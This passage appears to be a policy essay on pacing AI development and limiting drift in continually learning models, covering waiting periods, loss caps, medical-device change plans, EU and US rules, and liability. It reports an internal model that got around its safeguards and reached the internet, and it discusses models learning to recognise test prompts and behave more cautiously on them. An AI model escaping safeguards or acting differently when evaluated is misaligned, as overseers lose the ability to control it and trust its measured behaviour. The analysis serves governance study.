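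Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure to keep pace and satisfy investors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The gap looks like the partial loosening calculated for the two-company example.

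The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, its researchers would have to use the previous model about a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would never use the newest model, because its successor would arrive before the wait ended.

Even so, the waits may delay progress only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to a published model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures depend heavily on the model of progress. If they are roughly right, Anthropic probably chose a limit that slows it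 only a little, which is weaker evidence that a company would keep one that slowed it a lot.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since shares move for many reasons, but the price would more likely have fallen if investors had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose its lead.

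Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the series, that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. In November, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint can also spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect.

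In at least one case, a competitor has matched a company's commitment. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers with roughly the access of an employee, and by early December OpenAI had done the same. Anthropic's commitment may not have prompted OpenAI's, because the White House had called for similar steps in between. Hosting outside testers also costs a company far less than a slower product does.

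Others doubt that Anthropic's restraint is consistent or sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China.

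OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published a reply of sorts, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

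*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on safeguards before each step up in capability. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows. This is much like moving an anchor's reference after a round of testing. Raising a limit this way can be sensible, but the limit would erode if the tests got easier, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened without examining the tests.

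### A shared cap, and why it would miss online learning

A limit that every company accepts would remove the advantage of loosening it alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026 based on pretraining loss (often expressed as perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Developers would agree on a level and commit not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. They would then set the next level.

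Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories rarely share such data. In the repeated games described earlier, restraint lasts only if each company can see what the other is doing, and this exchange made that slightly easier.

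Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but, by itself, a poor basis for a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives figures for four older OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
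| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's extra capability comes from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Because of this weakness, the cap would do little to limit online learning. Cursor and Trajectory both train models after pretraining, using reinforcement learning on what users do. A company could obey the cap and still let its released models learn without limit. Kaplan argues that a cap would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can make a model misbehave. By the same reasoning, a cap might push some developers towards more learning after release, since that would be one of the remaining ways to improve a product.

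Companies could also game a limit on pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer can make its figure look worse at almost no cost. Making a finished model look less capable, however, means either selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would have a high loss because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think the cap would do some good alongside other measures.

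Companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A shared limit on loss per token would therefore be stricter for one company than for the other.

Nobody in this exchange proposed a shared limit on drift. Such a limit would have a similar problem, because companies would have to agree on which prompts to measure. But it would at least measure the right thing, which is the released model's behaviour after every kind of training.

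### Why some limits held

Competition alone doesn't explain why companies loosened some limits and added others, because the same companies faced roughly the same rivals in both cases. In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a model. One difference is that the promise could have kept Anthropic out of the race for as long as its safety research took, while the delay is planned to end in January, although Amodei says he will extend it if he isn't satisfied. The company can also change the 14-day wait whenever it likes. Anthropic seems to have been much more willing to accept a restriction when it could limit how much ground it would lose.

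It also mattered who could see what was lost. Delaying a model that doesn't exist yet by six weeks takes nothing away from Anthropic's current customers. GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal concerned a product already in use, and OpenAI had fresh figures on what people liked. A tight anchor would be more like the GPT-4o case, because the company's dashboards would show a small loss every week, in accept rates or dissatisfied messages, but would not show the harm the anchor prevented.

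OpenAI adopted stricter rules after the sycophancy episode and after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that a visible failure can outweigh those figures, at least for a while. This is somewhat reassuring about sudden failures, but slow drift may never cause enough harm at any one time to force a change.

No one knows how long the new limits will last. In early December the 14-day wait was less than a week old, and no rival had yet released a model that made waiting a serious disadvantage. Other companies can also see when a model is released late, but they would probably learn of a quietly loosened update cap only from their own sales figures.

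## What keeps limits in place: buyers, liability and law

Competition leads developers to loosen limits on learning only if customers value faster learning more than a model that stays the same. Many business customers prefer a stable model. Suppose a bank has built software that expects a coding assistant's replies in a fixed format. An update that makes the replies friendlier could please most users but break the bank's software.

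### Buyers who want the same model next month

Providers meet this demand with version pinning. A business that calls a model from its own software can name an exact version, and the provider keeps serving those weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites GPT-4-0613 as a version name that everyone understands. The provider decides how long to keep a pinned version, and it has a reason to retire old ones because they take up chips that could serve newer ones. Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model.

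Much of the appeal comes from avoiding the cost of re-testing. If the bank spends $50,000 checking its software each time the model changes, and changes version twice a year, it pays $100,000 a year. Monthly updates would cost $600,000, so a faster-learning assistant would have to be worth an extra $500,000 a year to the bank. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 versions a year, which would be too expensive for the bank to test.

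There is less evidence of customers paying for stability, and the clearest case involves consumers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. An update to GPT-4o that April had made its answers flattering to users, and people who pay to keep a familiar version also keep its faults.

The evidence that business customers expect steady behaviour is indirect. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) warns technology companies about behavioural drift, in which a system's real outputs diverge from the behaviour the company tested. It advises them to compare the prices an AI system offers identical customers from one week to the next, and to freeze any automated deal that falls below a minimum profit margin. It also advises sellers to write contracts that describe drift as a natural characteristic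 of AI rather than a breach, and to cap their liability for it. Sellers would hardly need such a clause if their customers didn't expect steady behaviour. But if the clause becomes standard, a customer who notices drift will have little claim against the seller.

The same customers also want their AI systems to stop repeating mistakes. The newsletter Gradient Flow counts more than 20 start-ups built around systems that learn from use. Its article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* forecasts that businesses will first adopt memories and revised instructions, with a person approving each change, because these are easy to inspect and undo. Routine weight updates face what it calls a "trust problem", and buyers will want good answers on poisoned data, audits and rollback before they accept them. If that is right, buyers favour something like a moderate limit with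 a tested reference, which is also roughly what the evidence on capability supports.

Pinning a model version does little to protect anyone except the customers who pin. A provider can sell a frozen version to cautious customers and a freely learning one to the rest. The customers most likely to complain about drift then stop using the learning version, which reduces the pressure to limit it. Someone who wants exploit code would pick the version that has learned to write it.

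### What a medical device may learn

Makers of medical devices in the United States can't loosen a limit just to match a rival. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most of the riskier devices before they go on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A maker that changes the device later generally has to make another submission, which would be impractical for a device that learned every day.

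In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the maker can make those changes without another submission. Changes outside the plan can still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) describes the final guidance of December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

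The guidance allows for a device that learns by itself. According to Healthcare Dive, the maker must specify whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients. Each planned change must also be specific enough to test.

The maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original device. Within subgroups of patients, it also could not perform worse than the previous version by more than an agreed margin.

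Comparing each update with the previous version works like an update cap, because it limits each decline but not the total, while a fixed target works like an anchor. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases and each update may lower that by up to 2 percentage points. Five updates could each pass and together bring detection down to 80%. A fixed target of 85% would block the third update, which would bring detection down to 84%.

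Such a plan limits how the device performs, but Fibresolve's weights could change a great deal as long as the new version passed its tests. The plan should therefore reduce capability less than an anchor that penalises every change. This works because the maker can check whether a diagnosis is right, whereas a developer has no comparable test for whether a coding assistant is still honest.

Few makers have used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The final guidance came out only in December of that year, so the figure mostly describes early adopters. But in May 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported on a study that found most makers still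 had no plan and called this a "missed opportunity". Presumably far fewer devices learn in use than have a plan, because a plan can also cover a device like Fibresolve, which stays frozen between updates.

Learning after release may not be worth much to these companies, or they may find the plans hard to write, since a maker has to know what it will want to change before it has sold anything. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, surgeons worry that without good plans, review could delay improvements that would help patients, but they don't quantify the delay. The medical market is therefore good evidence that a legal limit can hold while companies compete, but it is little help in estimating how much capability the limit sacrifices.

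### European and American rules on "substantial" changes

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. A provider must assess a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider decided on it before the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

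A credit-scoring system could therefore keep adjusting to new repayment data within bounds its provider had written down. A learned change outside those bounds would require a new assessment if it affected the system's compliance. But for most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no equivalent of the FDA checks the plan. A company under commercial pressure could set wide bounds at the start and never have to loosen them.

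The exception in Article 43(4) has hardly any track record because it has been in use for four months at most. The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk rules to most listed uses from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

A coding assistant usually falls outside the high-risk list, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the model underneath it. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Hardly any customer would reach that threshold. But a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the amount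 of computing is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

The guidelines count further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, and developers of the most capable models must assess their risks throughout it. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. In those four weeks or so, Cursor's cycle could produce about 134 versions. Nobody could fully evaluate each one before release, so a developer would have to test occasional snapshots and rely on less demanding checks in between.

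European privacy law gives companies another reason to limit what goes into the weights. People can ask a company to erase their personal data, and *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on secure AI, notes that European regulators want companies to consider ways of removing such data from trained models. If a customer's data has changed shared weights, the company could restore an older checkpoint but would lose everything the model had since learned from everyone else. Keeping personal details in notes or private adapters avoids that loss.

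Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a developer's reporting duty also depends on how much a model has changed. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". If a developer compares each update only with the one before, perhaps none will qualify, even if the model changes a lot over a year. Comparing each update with the last version that had a report would solve this. Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained an exception for planned learning much like the European one, but legislators delayed the Act before it could take effect.

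### A legal limit on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a more direct rule in January 2026. A released model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated, and moving too far would automatically trigger a new evaluation. In the same post, the initiative suggested requiring logs of what a model has learned, separating the parts that can learn from stable parts that hold safety behaviour, and continuing certification after release. It acknowledged that none of these ideas is fully developed.

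The distance is fairly easy to measure once everyone agrees on the prompts. If the coding assistant refuses 90% of doubtful requests at release and that rate falls by one percentage point a month, a threshold of 0.02 nats of forward KL on those requests would trigger a new evaluation after about seven months, when the refusal rate reached 83%. A threshold of 0.005 nats would trigger one after three to four months. The distance grows roughly with the square of the change, so a threshold four times as strict only doubles the number of evaluations.

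The choice of prompts has a far greater effect on how much useful learning the rule blocks. If the assistant's success rate with a new library rises from 20% to 60%, its behavior on questions about that library shifts by 0.33 nats, nearly 17 times the larger threshold. Applying the same threshold to programming questions would therefore stop the assistant for re-testing almost as soon as it learned anything useful. Limiting the rule to doubtful requests would block little useful learning, but it would miss any harmful change that nobody had thought to list.

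The number of answers sampled also limits how small a change a regulator could detect. Testers need roughly 7,500 answers from each version of a model to distinguish a refusal rate of 90% from one of 89% with reasonable confidence. A program can grade that many refusals inexpensively, but having experts judge whether that many answers give real help with a biological weapon would be expensive.

A company that knew the test prompts could evade the rule by training the assistant to refuse exactly those requests while becoming more lenient with others. Keeping the prompts secret would make this harder. But the Oxford post describes how a similar problem could arise without dishonesty, if a model gradually learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of tests and became more cautious in answering them. Measured drift would then look small even though the model behaved differently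 with ordinary users.

The post's suggested remedy is to check the model's internal workings instead of its answers. If researchers had found the 50 internal features that produce refusals, for example, they could check after every batch of updates whether those features were still there, and might notice damage before any refusal failed. Current methods mostly describe a model that isn't changing, so this remains a hope.

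A limit on how far a model's weights can drift could also push learning into written instructions, as in Fast-Slow Training, so a regulator would have to test the weights and the instructions together.

### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants a law that would slow a different kind of learning, the use of one model to improve the next. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days.

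A waiting period looks easier to measure than drift because it needs only a date and a way to identify the model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the checkpoint's exact weights. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

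How the rule applies to a model that keeps learning depends on what counts as a new model. The hash changes with every update, however small. In annawang's design, once any checkpoint in a family of models is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, every checkpoint in the family would have to wait from then on. The model used for comparison stays the same while the learner improves, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making the improvement in small steps.

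Continuing to train a checkpoint's own weights would not count as using it. A company could therefore let an internal learner run without a break, but with a 60-day wait its researchers would always work with a version at least 60 days old. The learner could not get immediate feedback from their work, which is the main advantage of online learning. annawang considered blocking further training too, but rejected this partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

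Amodei's proposal would do much less to restrict products. A coding assistant that learns from customers isn't obviously helping to build a future frontier model, even though its work supplies training data for its next version. As Parekh notes, the rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would probably exclude most start-ups selling continual learning.

Another of Amodei's five principles would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A model that never stops learning starts training only once, so the law would need a further trigger, such as a fixed amount of drift, to require a second assessment.

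A company could also break the waiting period on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors can't verify even a simple delay without a reliable account of how the company uses all its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe such an account, in which companies would log every job and state whether customers' requests feed into training. Outsiders would then at least learn how much a company trains on its users.

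Small amounts of learning would be hard to catch this way. In Dean and Larsen's example, 2% of a company's computing goes to customer requests that it later trains on. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing, the error is three times as large as that 2%. Such an audit could catch a secret frontier training run more easily than a coding assistant that learned slightly faster than its developer admitted.

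Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that a rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. They assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which they consider generous. Two months may be useful for testing, and if the capability lost is that small, companies would find the rule easier to accept.

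Congress has not passed anything like this. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although the White House may resist. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor. States could then still add their own limits on models that learn in use.

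### Open weights and foreign products

A legal limit on developers stops working once anyone can download the model. An open-weight developer could release a checkpoint that met every rule, and a user could then let it learn without any limit. The developer couldn't measure how far those copies drifted or restore them to an earlier version. A waiting period could delay the original release but wouldn't limit what people did afterwards.

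Rules on what businesses may sell or use are harder to escape. A hospital that wants an authorised device must buy from a maker that has satisfied the FDA, wherever the maker is based and whichever model it started from. Of the 28 devices with change control plans in 2024, 11 came from developers outside the United States, including three from Israel and two from France. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe. Such rules would do little to stop a programmer from running a freely learning assistant at home, but a bank's compliance department could insist on a product that meets them.

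Foreign competition is a more serious objection to a waiting period, because a Chinese developer doesn't need to sell anything in America to gain ground while American companies wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this matters more than a few months' lead in research.

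These replies are less convincing for models that learn during use. A Chinese assistant with millions of users could learn from them without copying an American model, and extra chips don't replace feedback from real work. But the capability at stake is probably smaller, since a company could get part of the benefit from one round of training before release. A rule that allowed tested updates would give up much less capability than one that froze every model.

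### Who pays when a model has drifted

Liability gives a company a financial reason to keep its limit. In the two-company example, a company that is the only one to loosen its limit brings in an extra $8 million a year and causes $12 million of harm, so it keeps the limit only if it expects to pay more than two thirds of that harm. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would change the company's decision only if it already expected to pay close to $8 million or expected several fines.

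A company's expected liability depends on what victims can prove. The Oxford post warns that when a learning model causes harm, the cause could be the original training, something it learned from users, or both, while liability law relies on someone being able to point to a decision. Suppose the law makes the company responsible for all $12 million, but victims can prove their case for only half of it. The company then expects to pay $6 million, and loosening the limit is still profitable. If detailed logs let victims prove 80%, the company expects to pay $9.6 million and keeps the limit. Mandatory logs could therefore protect a limit without restricting what the model learns. Without a mandate, a company would have a reason to keep poor records.

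New European product-liability rules will cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later if it comes from an update under the manufacturer's control. If a company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective, so companies have much less reason to keep poor records.

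The rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but don't cover a business's lost profits. They also exclude free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so the developer of an open model that learns freely may face little of the pressure that commercial developers face.

Contracts can move much of the remaining cost to customers. A seller that follows Gartner's advice would exclude drift from its warranties, cap its liability and make the customer responsible for checking risky outputs. The bank from the earlier example would then bear most of its own losses, so it might insist on a pinned version. But a contract between the seller and the bank doesn't bind outsiders. If somebody breaks into a hospital's computers with code from an assistant that has gradually stopped refusing such requests, the cap wouldn't apply to any claim by the hospital,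 which never agreed to it.

Liability gives companies a reason to keep to the limits they publish, but it could also discourage them from publishing any. If a company promises to stay within 0.02 nats of the vetted checkpoint and then quietly moves to 0.05, the broken promise would be obvious evidence for a future plaintiff. A legal duty to publish some limit would remove the advantage of staying silent, though a company could still choose a loose one.

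Liability is weakest for very large harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $10 billion has little more reason to fear a $100 billion judgment than a $10 billion one. Insurance or a reserve fund would help if an insurer tracked how far the model had drifted and charged more as it drifted further. In the worst cases, such as a drifting model that helps with a biological weapon, a limit set in advance is likely to protect people better than a lawsuit afterward.
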